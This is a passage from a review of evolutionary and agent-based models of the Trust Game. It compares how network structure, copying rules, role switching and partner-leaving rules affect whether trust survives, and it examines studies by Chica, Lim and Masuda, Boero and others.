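In a large well-mixed population, trust collapses if there are any untrustworthy trustees at the start. An untrustworthy trustee always earns *R*<sub>U</sub>/*R*<sub>T</sub> times as much as a trustworthy one, so the untrustworthy share of trustees grows as long as anyone invests. As that share grows, trustors earn less and less, and they die out. Abbass and colleagues tested a starting population made up almost entirely of trustors, with very few untrustworthy trustees. Trustworthy trustees multiplied quickly at first because there were so many trustors, but untrustworthy trustees then overtook them.

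Some trustworthy trustees remain but have nothing to return, as in Kumar and colleagues' game. Fewer remain at higher multipliers, because trustors last longer and untrustworthiness has more time to spread. If the population contains no untrustworthy trustees, trustors and trustworthy trustees settle into a stable mix in which trustors make up (*R*<sub>T</sub> − 1)/(2*R*<sub>T</sub> − 1) of the population, or about 45 percent when *R*<sub>T</sub> is 6.

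### The group game on a network

In *A Networked N-player Trust Game and its Evolutionary Dynamics* (Chica Serrano, Chiong and colleagues, 2018), agents played this game only with their neighbours and copied only their neighbours. Trust could then survive even when a substantial number of agents started out untrustworthy.

The network that produced the most trust depended on how hard the game was. A game counted as easy when betrayal earned little more than honesty, or when almost no agents were untrustworthy at the start. In easy games, trust was highest on dense networks where all agents had similar degrees. In harder games, it was highest on sparse networks with unequal degrees. Density probably matters because a dense network resembles a well-mixed population, where a betrayer never runs out of trustors. In a sparse network, a betrayer can ruin only a few neighbours before it stops earning.

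Chica and Chiong then worked with Ramasco and Abbass to test how much the result depended on the copying rule. *Effects of update rules on networked N-player trust game dynamics* (Chica, Chiong and colleagues, 2017) describes a first version, with 1,024 agents on a square lattice or a scale-free network with an average degree of 4. They set *R*<sub>T</sub> to 6 and measured the temptation to betray as the extra share that a dishonest trustee earns, (*R*<sub>U</sub> − *R*<sub>T</sub>)/*R*<sub>T</sub>. They tried temptations of 0.11, 0.33 and 0.66, which correspond to *R*<sub>U</sub> values of about 6.7, 8 and 10. They ran each simulation for 5,000 steps and repeated it 100 times.

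They compared four rules. The last column gives the outcome on the lattice at a temptation of 0.66, with 30 percent of agents starting as trustors, 25 percent as trustworthy trustees and 45 percent as untrustworthy trustees.

| Rule | How an agent updates | Untrustworthy agents at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional imitation | Copies its highest-earning neighbour if that neighbour earned more than it did | None |
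| Unconditional imitation with noise | Does the same 90 percent of the time, and otherwise copies a random neighbour | None |
| Proportional imitation | Looks at one neighbour and, if that neighbour earned more, copies it with a probability proportional to the difference | Partly dominant |
| Moran rule | Copies any neighbour, with higher earners more likely | Totally dominant |

In the same game on the same lattice, betrayers either disappeared or came to control the population, depending only on how agents copied each other.

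Proportional imitation is slow as well as random. An agent copies a neighbour with a probability equal to the difference in their earnings divided by the largest difference the game allows. For an agent with four neighbours at a temptation of 0.66, that maximum is about 41, so the agent has only about a 10 percent chance of copying a neighbour that earned 4 more.

The payoffs suggest that copying the best neighbour removes dishonest trustees because they run out of trustors. At a temptation of 0.66, a dishonest trustee with four trustors around it earns about 40, but if all four copy it, it earns nothing. An honest trustee can lose its trustors in the same way, but other trustees nearby can then become trustors. When a trustee's neighbours are one trustor and three other trustees, and all the trustees in the area are honest, it earns 1.5 and the trustor earns 5, so the trustee can do better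 by becoming a trustor. If the trustees are all dishonest, the trustee earns 2.5 and the trustor loses 1, so no trustee has a reason to become a trustor.

In simulations by Chica and colleagues, some agents using unconditional imitation alternated between trustor and trustworthy trustee, completing a cycle every two steps. The lattice filled with sponge-like clusters in which trustworthy trustees had at least one trustor nearby. Under the Moran rule, an agent can copy a neighbour that earns less than the best one, or less than the agent itself, so dishonesty can spread where unconditional imitation would have prevented it.

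The ranking of the rules changed on scale-free networks, where the Moran rule and proportional imitation produced more wealth than unconditional imitation at a temptation of 0.11, though the Moran rule did so only from a narrower range of starting populations. At a temptation of 0.66, trust failed on these networks under all four rules.

At a temptation of 0.66, proportional imitation left some trust on the lattice but none on the scale-free network. This seems to conflict with the 2018 finding that unequal degrees help when the game is hard, since that study also used proportional imitation. The two results may describe different conditions, because the 2018 study covered more networks and also counted a game as hard when many agents were untrustworthy at the start. Even so, unequal degrees do not help in every hard game.

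The journal version by Chica, Chiong and colleagues (2019) used 14,400 agents, counted each agent's earnings from its neighbours' groups as well as its own, and replaced the Moran rule with the similar Wright-Fisher process. Unconditional imitation again eliminated every untrustworthy agent on the lattice at 0.66, while neither the Wright-Fisher process nor proportional imitation sustained trust in such hard games. At 0.33, proportional imitation also depended on the starting mix and did badly when only 5 or 10 percent of agents began as trustworthy trustees. The small lattice therefore does not explain the difference between the rules.

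### The same strategies, but in pairs

In the group game, trustors lose nothing by being grouped together, provided that the group includes an honest trustee. In the two-player game, two trustors who meet have nobody to invest in, and two trustees have nothing to invest, so both pairs earn zero. Wang (2023), in *Evolution of trust in structured populations*, analysed the two-player game on networks where all agents have the same degree, assuming that earnings influence copying only slightly. Wang kept the three strategies and the condition that honesty produces more wealth than betrayal.

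Trustors died out under all four copying rules that Wang examined, just as they did in a well-mixed population. The network even made things worse for them. Without any untrustworthy trustees, trustors and trustworthy trustees can coexist, and the trustors' share on a network with four neighbours per agent, for *R*<sub>T</sub> = 1.8, is:

| Setting | Trustors |
|---|---|
| Well-mixed population | 31% |
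| Death-birth updating | 27% |
| Imitation, where the agent's own strategy is also a candidate | 23% |
| Comparison with one neighbour | 12% |

Network reciprocity cannot help here, because it brings like agents together, and trustors and trustees earn money only from each other.

Clustering also fails to protect honest trustees when copying is almost random. Honest and dishonest trustees then have the same number of neighbouring trustors on average, so the dishonest ones always earn more. In Chica and colleagues' simulations, earnings strongly influence copying, so a dishonest trustee can lose the trustors around it while an honest one keeps its own.

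Wang did find one way in which networks favoured honesty. After the trustors have died out, the remaining trustees can be a stable population with a larger honest share than in a well-mixed population. With *R*<sub>T</sub> at 1.8 and *R*<sub>U</sub> at 2, the maximum stable honest share rises from 56 percent to 89 percent if agents compare themselves with one neighbour. But these populations are stable because a few new trustors would fail in them, so trustors cannot return to this network even when more than four in five trustees are honest.

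### Both roles at once

In *To Be a Truster or Not to Be*, Lim and Masuda (2024) used agents that play both roles, like those of Kumar and colleagues, but had them play in groups. Each agent has one of the same four strategies. In each group, some members act as trustors and the rest as trustees, and an agent's payoff is its expected average over the two roles.

The trustees share the value of the investments equally. If all contributions count the same, a trustor gains *r* when every trustee is honest and loses the unit it invested when none is. For each unit it receives, an honest trustee keeps *r* and a dishonest one keeps 1. Lim and Masuda set *r* between 0.5 and 1. A higher *r* makes honesty more productive and betrayal less tempting.

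They also make each additional trustor's contribution worth *w* times the previous one. Three contributions are worth 3 in total when *w* is 1, about 2 when *w* is 0.6 and about 5.2 when *w* is 1.6. Values above 1 represent synergy, as when several firms together can place an order that none could afford alone, and values below 1 represent diminishing returns.

In a well-mixed population, trust died out whatever the value of *w*. With *w* = 1 and *r* = 0.8, full cooperators earn more than full defectors if they make up more than 62.5 percent of a population of only those two types. But agents that invest and then betray earn more than cooperators in any mix of the two, and full defectors earn more than agents that invest and betray. The population can therefore move from cooperation to full defection in two steps. Lim and Masuda proved that it always ends with no investment, and with honest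 and dishonest trustees who receive nothing.

They placed 1,024 agents on a square lattice or on a scale-free network with an average degree of about 4. An agent with *d* neighbours belongs to *d* + 1 groups, one centred on itself and one on each neighbour, and adds up its earnings from all of them. Agents copied one neighbour at a time under the Fermi rule, with the same noise (0.1) that Kumar and colleagues used.

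Trust and honesty now survived on both networks, even with *w* = 1. On the lattice, agents that invest and return persisted when *r* exceeded a threshold. Lim and Masuda estimated this threshold, *r*\*, by placing a cluster of full cooperators next to a cluster of full defectors and finding the *r* at which agents on either side of the border earn the same. For a straight border and *w* = 1, the threshold is 7/13, or about 0.54.

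The outcome stayed similar when only one agent in 64 began as a full cooperator, when the population fell to 256, when the average degree rose to 12, and when earnings influenced copying a hundred times less strongly.

Synergy (*w* above 1) let cooperators survive at lower values of *r* on the lattice but made survival harder on scale-free networks. A *w* below 1 made survival harder on the lattice and did only mild damage on scale-free networks. These effects grew with the share of group members acting as trustors. With one trustor in a group of five, *w* made no difference on the lattice, because there was no second contribution whose value it could change.

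Lim and Masuda explained the scale-free result with two linked hubs, one a full cooperator and one a full defector, each surrounded by agents of its own type. If *p* is the share of group members who act as trustors and the groups are very large, the cooperating hub earns more only if

$$r > \frac{w}{2[p + (1-p)w]} \quad \text{for } w > 1$$

With *w* = 2, the threshold is 0.71 when three fifths of the members are trustors and 0.83 when four fifths are. When *w* is 1 or less, the threshold vanishes.

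The formula follows from how the hubs earn their income. With synergy, the last contributions in a large group are worth far more than the first, so both hubs earn nearly all their income from the group around the cooperating hub. The defecting hub belongs to that group because the hubs are linked, so it profits from the cooperators' synergy almost as much as if it were at the center of their cluster. On a lattice, groups have only five members, and a defector at the border belongs to fewer groups full of cooperators than a cooperator does.

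### Starting with honest hubs

On scale-free networks, the hubs' starting strategies also mattered. In some simulations, Lim and Masuda assigned the strategy of investing and returning to the quarter of agents with the most links, and split the other three strategies equally and at random among the rest. Far more cooperators survived than when all four strategies were distributed at random, and they survived over a wider range of *r* and *w*.

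Putting agents that return money but do not invest at the hubs worked about as well. These agents did not become common, but full cooperators did. An honest hub probably makes investing profitable for its many neighbours, and some of the investors are honest as well. A mixture of the two honest strategies at the hubs worked best.

In the journal version, Lim and Masuda (2026) found that choosing the hubs' strategies raised the average payoff from 42% to 78% of what a population of full cooperators would earn, averaged over the settings they tried. The intervention happens only once, at the start, and players then copy one another as usual.

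That differs from Kumar and colleagues' game, where hubs seemed to protect whatever strategy they had. It also depends on a planner who knows which agents have the most links and can change their behaviour before anyone else's.

### How much do the payoffs explain?

The models are easiest to compare when one trustor invests one unit with one trustee. For this case, the table gives the change in the pair's total wealth and two measures of how attractive honesty is. In the last column, the benefit is how much more the trustor gets when the trustee is honest, and the cost is how much the trustee gives up by being honest.

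| Model | Total gain if the trustee is honest | Total gain if it betrays | Betrayer's payoff divided by honest payoff | Benefit of honesty divided by its cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumar and colleagues, *x* = 1, *r* = 0.5 | +2 | +2 | 2 | 1 |
| Chica and colleagues, temptation 0.33 | +11 | about +7 | 1.33 | about 3 |
| Lim and Masuda, *r* = 0.8, *w* = 1 | +1.6 | 0 | 1.25 | 9 |

In Kumar and colleagues' model, the trustee doubles its payoff by betraying, and the pair's total payoff does not fall. In the other two models, betrayal raises the betrayer's payoff by only a quarter or a third, and the pair loses either 4 units or its whole gain.

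When a straight border on a square lattice separates agents that trust and return from agents that trust and betray, the payoffs determine which side wins. With Kumar and colleagues' payoffs, the betrayer at the border earns more than the returner across from it. With Lim and Masuda's payoffs in the same two-player setting, the returner gains about 0.58 per game and the betrayer 0.23. In both calculations, agents play each role half the time, so the reversal comes from the payoffs alone.

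The last column of the table shows why. A returner at the border has three honest neighbours out of four, and a betrayer has one. The returner therefore receives an honest return from two more neighbours than the betrayer, but pays for honesty with all four. It earns more only if the benefit of an honest return is more than twice its cost. This benefit-to-cost ratio is only 1 in Kumar and colleagues' game. In Lim and Masuda's simulations, agents also earn money in their neighbours' groups, which raises the required ratio from 2 to about 3.3. At *r* = 0.8 the actual ratio is 9, well above both thresholds.

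In Chica and colleagues' game, the ratio is 1 divided by the temptation, or about 9, 3 and 1.5 at the three levels they tried. The border calculation does not carry over exactly because their agents hold one role at a time. Still, at a temptation of 0.66, where honesty has the smallest advantage, the population had either no betrayers or a majority of them, depending on the copying rule.

Payoffs therefore explain most of the disagreement between Kumar and colleagues and Lim and Masuda. Both models use the same copying rule and noise, have agents play both roles, and were run on lattices and scale-free networks with populations of similar size. The remaining difference is that Lim and Masuda's agents play in groups, which makes the border harder for cooperators to hold, so it can't explain why trust survives in their model. Simulating Kumar and colleagues' model with only the payoffs changed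 would settle whether payoffs are the cause.

In the laboratory game, a trustee who keeps the money leaves the total payoff unchanged. A supplier who takes an advance and delivers poor goods reduces the total, because the buyer loses more than the supplier saves. The group models are closer to the supplier case, so their results cannot explain why people trust one another in the laboratory game.

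### What role switching and copying rules add

Trust can survive even when honesty does not create wealth. Trust survived in Wang and colleagues' model, which used a chessboard lattice and Kumar and colleagues' payoffs, because what a trustee returned did not enrich its rivals.

It is also not enough for honesty to create wealth. It does so in Wang's two-player analysis, but trustors still die out, because agents of the same kind cannot trade with one another and earnings barely affect which strategies agents copy. Agents that play both roles avoid the first problem, since two full cooperators can always trade. Games played in groups largely avoid it too, since a single trustee is enough for all the trustors around it.

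In the three-strategy game, players can also switch roles, so a trustor that copies a successful betrayer stops investing and competes for the remaining investments. Betrayers therefore lose income faster than they would if trustors could only stop investing. On a lattice, betrayers can end up clustered together, where they earn nothing and may copy an honest neighbour. In a well-mixed population, they have the same access to the remaining trustors as everyone else, and honest players cannot form a separate area.

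Wang and colleagues doubt that switching roles in this way is realistic. They see no reason why a trustee could change its social position and become an investor merely because investors earn more, and they point out that in a hierarchical society some people are always trustors and others mostly trustees. The objection is strong for banks and their customers, but weaker for people who trade as equals. Lim and Masuda give the example of a company that buys materials as part of one consortium and sells components as part of another.

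Among the copying rules, unconditional imitation is the most favourable to trust on a lattice at high temptation, but it requires each agent to know what all its neighbours earned and to copy the highest earner without error. A noisy version, in which agents make one choice in ten at random, works equally well. Proportional imitation requires an agent to know the earnings of only one neighbour, but in hard games that was not enough to keep betrayers from spreading.

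## Does it help if agents can drop partners who return too little?

In the model by Boero and colleagues, letting agents drop partners who return too little helps a lot if every cut link is replaced with a new one, but hardly at all if only agents who have lost all their partners get a new one. In the first case, the average investment rose from about 3.6 to 4.6 units out of 10, and the average return doubled. This happened because trustworthy agents came to play a larger share of the games, not because any agent became more trustworthy.

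The agents do not copy one another, unlike those in most of the models so far. Each agent's behaviour comes from one participant in a laboratory experiment and stays the same throughout. The article by Boero and colleagues appeared as a preprint in 2010 and in the journal *Social Networks* in October 2012, with Bravo as first author. The published version has the same simulation results and adds details about the experiment and about how unequally links were distributed among the agents at the end.

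### The students behind the agents

The 108 students, half from the University of Brescia and half from the University of Turin, played in six groups of 18 in spring 2009. The trustor and trustee each started every period with 10 units, and the trustee could return money from their own 10 as well as from the tripled investment. Everyone played ten periods, alternating roles, and knew the number of periods in advance. Partners changed every period and stayed anonymous, so nobody could reward or punish a previous partner.

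Trustors invested 3.48 on average and got back 2.79, losing 0.69 per game. The published version by Boero and colleagues adds that the most common investment was 2, the most common return was 0, and both tended to fall over the ten periods. Trust and trustworthiness were somewhat below the average that Johnson and Mislin found in earlier experiments. Boero's team explains this by noting that the participants were students, that earlier Italian experiments also produced low figures, and that playing both roles tends to reduce cooperation.

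Two figures in the articles are inconsistent with the rest. The published version puts returns at about 32 percent of the tripled investment, but the two averages imply 27 percent, perhaps because the higher figure averages the percentages of individual games. Both versions also give an exchange rate of 2.5 euros per unit. At that rate, the roughly 135 units each player earned would have been worth more than 300 euros, but players took home about 15 euros, including 5 for showing up, so a unit was worth about 7 cents.

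### Three numbers for each person

Boero and colleagues summarised each student's behaviour in three numbers. An agent in the role of trustor invests

$$I_t = \alpha + \beta\,(R_{t-1} - I_{t-1})$$

and an agent in the role of trustee returns

$$R_t = \gamma\,(3I_t + 10)$$

*I* is the investment, *R* is the return and *t* is the period. *α* is what the agent invests when it has no recent profit or loss to react to. *β* is how strongly it reacts to its last result as trustor, and *γ* is the share it returns of all the money it holds, including its own 10 units.

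For example, a trustor with an *α* of 4 and a *β* of 0.2 who lost 1 unit last time invests 3.8. The trustee then holds 21.4 and, with a *γ* of 0.15, returns 3.2.

The fit succeeded for 105 of the 108 students. People who invested more also tended to return more, with a correlation of 0.44 between *α* and *γ*. *β* was not significantly related to either. Each student was trustor in only five periods, so *α* and *β* are estimated from at most five investments per person, and some of the differences between agents must be noise.

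To check the equations, Boero's team simulated the original experiment with 104 of the 105 agents, because the game needs pairs. Over 100 runs, the average investment was 3.57 and the average return was 2.76, close to the students' averages. This is a modest test, because the agents' parameters came from the same data.

### Fixed links leave trust where it was

Boero and colleagues then changed only who meets whom. On the networks, linked agents play each other twice per period, once in each role. The small-world network starts with four links per agent and rewires 1 percent of them. For the scale-free network, the preprint mentions a degree (links per agent) of 3, but the published article mentions an exponent of 3, which measures how unequal the agents' numbers of links are.

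The table gives the results for ten periods. The last two columns are correlations with an agent's earnings, which run from −1 to 1.

| Who meets whom | Invested | Returned | Earnings and *α* | Earnings and *γ* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New random partner each period, one role | 3.57 | 2.76 | −0.75 | −0.91 |
| New random partner each period, both roles | 3.57 | 2.76 | −0.74 | −0.92 |
| Fixed couples | 3.65 | 2.91 | −0.71 | −0.85 |
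| Everyone linked to everyone | 3.57 | 2.76 | −0.73 | −0.92 |
| Small-world network | 3.58 | 2.76 | −0.72 | −0.91 |
| Scale-free network | 3.61 | 2.80 | −0.46 | −0.69 |

None of these averages differed significantly from the experiment, and 30 periods gave practically the same figures as ten. Cooperative agents earned less on every network. Trustees returned about 13 percent of what they held, so each additional unit invested brought back only about 0.4 units. The disadvantage was smaller on the scale-free network, probably because earnings there also depended on how many links an agent had.

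Boero and colleagues take this as evidence against the argument that lasting ties are enough to sustain cooperation. They write that once cheating has eroded trust on a fixed network, lasting links only prolong mutual defection between agents who reciprocate. But trust did not erode in their fixed networks; it stayed near 3.6 for 30 periods.

Fixed networks had almost no way to increase cooperation in this design. Network reciprocity cannot arise because the agents never copy anyone and start in random positions, so a cooperator's neighbours are no more cooperative than anyone else's. The review *Networks of reliable reputations and cooperation* concludes that a network's effect depends on how individuals update their strategies, and the agents here never update theirs.

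Direct reciprocity also had little chance to develop, because trustees return a fixed share, which Boero's team measured among strangers who had no relationship to protect. Only trustors react to experience, and this had a small effect in the fixed couples. Investment and returns were slightly higher there than in any other fixed arrangement, and agents with a higher *β* earned slightly more (correlation 0.22).

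### Two rules for replacing a cut link

Boero and colleagues had to invent the rules for the dynamic networks because the experiment contained no information on how people leave partners. A trustor is satisfied if the trustee returns at least as much as in the previous period. A link can break if either agent is dissatisfied, except in the first two periods, when agents have nothing to compare.

The simulations used two rules for replacing cut links. Under one, only an agent who has lost all its links gets a new one, to a randomly chosen agent other than its last partner. Under the other, every cut link is replaced. One of the two former partners, chosen at random, forms a new link with a different agent, which keeps the total number of links constant but can leave some agents with none.

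The table gives the average investment and the average return for each rule, over 100 runs of 30 periods.

| Who gets a new link | Starting network | Periods 1–10 | Periods 11–20 | Periods 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only isolated agents | Couples | 3.65 / 2.92 | 3.67 / 2.95 | 3.68 / 2.96 |
| Only isolated agents | Everyone linked | 3.79 / 3.32 | 3.66 / 2.96 | 3.68 / 2.97 |
| One agent after every cut | Couples | 3.82 / 3.37 | 4.48 / 5.02 | 4.63 / 5.58 |
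| One agent after every cut | Ten links each | 4.11 / 4.00 | 4.43 / 4.85 | 4.49 / 5.02 |

When only isolated agents got new links, the network settled at about 1.67 links per agent from the ninth period on, whether agents started with 1 link or 103. When they started in couples, the average number of links could rise because a separation isolates both partners and each then forms a new link. The final networks consisted of small groups of two to eight agents, often with an especially cooperative agent at the centre.

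In the runs that began with everyone linked, cooperative agents did well briefly because they could leave most of the free-riders and still have partners. They lost that advantage once they were down to one or two links. The number of links fell from 5,356 to about 87, so the total amount invested per period fell by about 98 percent, even though the average investment per game barely changed.

When every cut link was replaced, trust grew throughout the simulations. When agents started in couples, a large cluster formed around the most cooperative agents, and many others ended up with no partner. In a typical run, agents with at least two links had an average *γ* of 0.22, compared with 0.10 for those with one link or none. When agents started with ten links each, none were isolated in the typical run, but cooperative agents again had the most links. The published version by Boero and colleagues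 adds a curve fitted to the number of links per agent. If the agents are ranked by their links, the curve implies that the best-connected agent had about five times as many links as the least connected one when the runs began with couples, and about four times as many when they began with ten links each.

The rules produce such different results because they differ in what happens after a cooperator leaves a free-rider. Suppose the cooperator had two partners. If only isolated agents get new links, the cooperator is left with one partner, while the free-rider immediately gets a new one if it has no others. The cooperator gains a link only when an isolated agent happens to be linked to it. If every cut link is replaced, the new link goes to the cooperator or the free-rider with equal probability. Links to cooperative agents last longer, so they accumulate, while links to free-riders keep breaking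 and moving elsewhere.

However, replacing every link both keeps up the number of games and ends the free-riders' guarantee of a partner. Boero and colleagues did not simulate a rule that replaced every link and still guaranteed everyone a partner, so their results do not show which of these effects matters more.

### Why cooperators earned more

The correlations between earnings and the agents' numbers changed sign along with the results.

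| Who gets a new link | Starting network | *α*, periods 1–10 | *γ*, periods 1–10 | *α*, periods 21–30 | *γ*, periods 21–30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only isolated agents | Couples | −0.78 | −0.80 | −0.68 | −0.66 |
| Only isolated agents | Everyone linked | 0.02 | 0.64 | −0.66 | −0.61 |
| One agent after every cut | Couples | −0.13 | 0.53 | 0.37 | 0.95 |
| One agent after every cut | Ten links each | 0.32 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.97 |

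Both the preprint and the published version contain an error about the runs that started with everyone linked. The text calls the correlations for periods 11 to 20 positive, but the table lists −0.72 for *α* and −0.66 for *γ*, and the negative values fit the rest of the account. The published version also states that trustful agents did better than others in the first ten periods of these runs. The preprint states only that they were not worse off, which better fits the correlation of 0.02 for those periods.

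Boero and colleagues attribute the positive correlations to the number of games, since trustworthy agents had more links and so more exchanges. A rough calculation supports this. With the average investment of 4.63, a trustee holds 23.9 units and keeps 18.6 if its *γ* is 0.22 or 21.5 if its *γ* is 0.10. If the two do equally well as trustors, the generous agent earns about 29.6 per link and period and the stingy one about 32.4, so the generous agent earns more in total once it has 10 percent more links.

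Every game also comes with a new endowment of 10, which makes links valuable whatever the players do. Without the endowments, the generous agent needs 30 percent more links to earn as much. The difference in links between cooperative and uncooperative agents was much larger, so the endowments do not explain the result.

It is less clear that trusting was profitable. Boero and colleagues conclude that investing became profitable from about the tenth period, because returns exceeded investments. But their trustees also return a share of their own endowment, even if they receive nothing. In the last ten periods, trustees returned about 23 percent of what they held. A trustor who sent nothing would have received 2.3 units, and one who sent 4.63 received 5.58. Sending 4.63 units therefore brought in only about 3.2 more. An extra unit invested is profitable only if *γ*, the share returned, is above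 one third, the same break-even point as in Kumar and colleagues' game.

Trustful agents nevertheless earned more than others, probably because they were also more trustworthy. The correlation between trust (*α*) and trustworthiness (*γ*) is 0.44, and the correlation between *γ* and earnings is 0.95 when the runs start from couples. If trust had no effect of its own, one would expect the correlation between *α* and earnings to be about 0.42, the product of the two. It is 0.37, so trusting more did not raise an agent's earnings beyond what its trustworthiness brought.

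### Did agents behave better, or did better agents play more?

The average return can rise because agents return more or because generous agents play more often. If one agent returns 22 percent, another returns 10 percent, and they play equally often, the average is 16 percent. If the more generous agent plays three times as often as the other, the average rises to 19 percent, although neither agent has changed how much it returns.

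Evolutionary biologists separate the two effects with Price's equation, which Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, writes in this form:

$$\Delta \bar{z} = \mathrm{Cov}(w, z) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta z)$$

Here, *z* is an agent's behaviour, *w* is its new share of the games divided by its old share, and Δ*z* is the change in its behaviour. The covariance measures sorting and is positive if agents with a high *z* play more than before. The remaining term measures change within agents. In the example, *w* is 1.5 for the generous agent and 0.5 for the other, so the covariance is 0.03 and the remaining term is zero. Gardner stresses that the equation is an identity and predicts nothing. It is useful here because the agents' *γ* never changes, so any rise in the average share returned must come from sorting.

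That share can be worked out from the published averages. Under random matching, trustees returned 2.76 of the 20.7 units they held, or 13.3 percent. In the last ten periods of the runs that started from couples and replaced every cut link, they returned 5.58 of 23.9, or 23.4 percent. The average return therefore rose by 2.82 units, which divides as follows:

| Source of the rise in returns | Units | Share of the rise |
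|---|---|---|
| Higher share returned, investment unchanged | 2.08 | 74% |
| Larger investment, share returned unchanged | 0.42 | 15% |
| Both changes together | 0.32 | 11% |

Roughly three quarters of the rise therefore comes from sorting among trustees, and the rest depends on the larger investments. Investments may be larger because trustors are getting better returns, or because trustors with a high *α* are playing more of the games.

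The average investment rose by 1.06 units, while the trustor's average result improved by 1.76, from a loss of 0.81 to a gain of 0.95. A trustor raises its investment by *β* for each unit of improvement, so reactions could explain the whole rise only if the average *β* were about 0.6. Boero and colleagues report average values of *β* only for a typical network in which just the isolated agents got new links. The average there was −0.21 for agents with more than two links and 0.22 for the others. A *β* of 0.2 would account for 0.35 of the 1.06 units, about a third.

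The true contribution is probably smaller, because agents with many links did not react more strongly than others. If anything, they reacted less, although the correlation between *β* and the number of links (−0.14) was not significant. Sorting, however, fits the figures well. In the typical run, agents with two or more links had an average *α* of 4.57, close to the average investment of 4.63, while agents with fewer links averaged 3.41.

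Noise in the fitted numbers probably makes sorting look stronger than it would be among the real students. A student who happened to return a lot in five periods becomes an agent who always returns a lot. The simulation therefore sorts agents partly by luck, and a real group would lose that part of the gain once people's behaviour returned to normal.

The fixed *γ* works in the opposite direction, because it prevents trustees from returning more when they fear losing a good trustor, which is one way partner choice could help. Jordan, Rand and colleagues (2013), in *Contagion of Cooperation in Static and Fluid Social Networks*, found that real players whose links changed quickly were fairly likely to switch to cooperation whatever their neighbours did, which they attribute to a wish to attract new partners. Melamed, Simpson and Harrell (2017), in *Prosocial Orientation Alters Network Dynamics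 and Fosters Cooperation*, found something closer to sorting, since changeable links raised cooperation only among players whom a questionnaire had classified as prosocial. Both experiments used the prisoner's dilemma rather than the Trust Game.

### What the rule for leaving partners assumes

Agents in this model drop partners for returning less than before, not for returning too little. An agent has reason to drop a partner whose return falls from 9 to 8, but not one who always returns 1 unit.

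Combined with fixed return shares, this has an odd consequence. A given trustee always returns the same percentage, so its return to the same trustor falls only if the trustor sends less. Take a trustor with an *α* of 4, a *β* of 0.5 and a lasting partner whose *γ* is 0.15:

| Period | Invested | Returned |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4.00 | 3.30 |
| 2 | 3.65 | 3.14 |
| 3 | 3.75 | 3.19 |
| 4 | 3.72 | 3.17 |

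Unless the program rounds the amounts, this trustor is dissatisfied in period 4 and may leave, although its own caution caused the fall and its partner has behaved the same way throughout. This may be why the agents with the most links in the small groups had a lower *β* than the others, since trustors who react strongly would break off more relationships.

The rule can therefore sort agents by trustworthiness only if they compare different partners. In runs that replaced every cut link, the correlation between *γ* and an agent's final number of links was above 0.9, so agents must have made such comparisons. The simplest possibility is that a trustor compares each new partner with the last one. With an investment of 4, a trustee with a *γ* of 0.2 returns 4.4 and one with a *γ* of 0.1 returns 2.2. A trustor who moved from the first to the second would leave again, while one who moved the other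 way would stay. A trustor would also stay with a mediocre partner after a very bad one.

Neither version explains what an agent with several partners compares, which could affect how strongly the rule sorts agents. The source code would settle this. The published article refers readers to its supplementary material for the code, but an online catalogue entry for the model by Boero and colleagues lists the code as not found.

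Boero's team justify the rule with Kahneman and Tversky's Prospect Theory, in which people judge outcomes against a reference point, such as what they had before. The theory makes a reference point plausible, but it doesn't show that people use last period's return as that point, or that they would leave over even the smallest fall. A fixed minimum, such as getting back at least what one invested, would be just as easy to defend and would punish stingy trustees directly.

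All agents in the model are also equally quick to leave a partner. In simulations of cooperators and defectors, *The evolution of prompt reaction to adverse ties* found that cooperation did worse when cooperators were less eager than defectors to change partners, and better when they were more eager. If more trustful agents were also more forgiving, the sorting would probably be weaker.

### How far the result can be trusted

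Boero and colleagues mark an average as different from the experiment if the difference is significant at the 10 percent level, which is looser than the usual 5 percent. At least one of their tests was also one-sided, testing only for an increase. When only isolated agents got new links, just one average met the 10 percent threshold: the return of 3.32 in the first ten periods of the runs that started with everyone linked. Its *p*-value was 0.075, which a two-sided test would have roughly doubled.

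Significance tests are a poor guide to simulations. Lofgren, Myers and Fefferman (2026), in *When is Enough Enough?*, argue that a modeller can make almost any difference significant by running the program more often. They suggest adding runs until the variance of the results, relative to their mean, stops changing. This objection applies only partly to Boero's team, who compared averages per agent and not per run, so more runs would not have enlarged their sample. A different weakness is that their *t*-test treats the two groups as separate people, although every simulated agent is modelled on one of the participants it is compared with.

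The sizes of the differences show a contrast between the two rules for replacing links that does not depend on the significance threshold. When agents started in couples and every cut link was replaced, investment and return in the last ten periods were 0.43 and 0.78 standard deviations above the experiment's averages. When only isolated agents got new links, both differences were below 0.1 standard deviations.

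The absence of copying matters more. Earnings have no consequences in this model, so a free-rider with no partners stays a free-rider and no one imitates a successful cooperator. If agents did copy higher earners, the correlations suggest that trustworthiness would at first spread where every cut link is replaced and decline where only isolated agents get new links. The later effects are uncertain because the correlations describe one fixed mix of 104 personalities. *Cooperation Prevails When Individuals Adjust Their Social Ties* combined copying with rewiring in the prisoner's dilemma and found that cooperators could eliminate defectors if links changed quickly enough.

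The agents also know nothing about anyone they have not played. They get new partners at random, so when a free-rider loses one trustor, the next trustor does not know how it behaved. The rise in trust therefore comes entirely from agents' own experience with their partners (image), not from what others report about them (reputation). A trustworthy agent without links cannot signal that it is trustworthy, so it has to wait until another agent happens to pick it or until it can form a link itself. Boero and colleagues point out that people often choose partners by visible signals such as accent or dress, and that prejudice in these choices can shut out strangers who would have been good partners.

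## What other ways of leaving or choosing partners have been modelled?

Agents in other models can leave a bad partner by moving to an empty place, picking different trustees, cutting a link when their trust falls too low, or ending a partnership outside any network. Leaving helps trust in several of these models, but only where agents can soon find a new partner. Agents that leave too readily can do harm, because they also give up on good partners who had bad luck.

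### Moving to an empty place

Zhu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Payoff-driven migration promotes the evolution of trust in networked populations*, left some places on a network empty so that agents could move away from their neighbours. They combined the group game of Abbass and colleagues with the Fermi rule, mostly on a square lattice with 1,024 places. In most runs the temptation to betray was 0.66, and 30 percent of agents started as trustors, 30 percent as trustworthy trustees and 40 percent as untrustworthy trustees.

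Each step begins with a game between neighbours. An agent then tries to leave with a probability equal to the share of untrustworthy trustees among its neighbours, and an agent without neighbours always tries. An agent that tries to leave picks a random empty place anywhere on the network and works out what it would earn there. The more it would gain, the more likely it is to move, and in the main runs agents judged the gain almost without error. For example, a trustor with one trustworthy and one untrustworthy neighbour earns 2. If it picked a place where its only neighbour was a trustworthy trustee, it would earn 5 there, so it would almost certainly move. After the moves, agents may copy one of their new neighbours.

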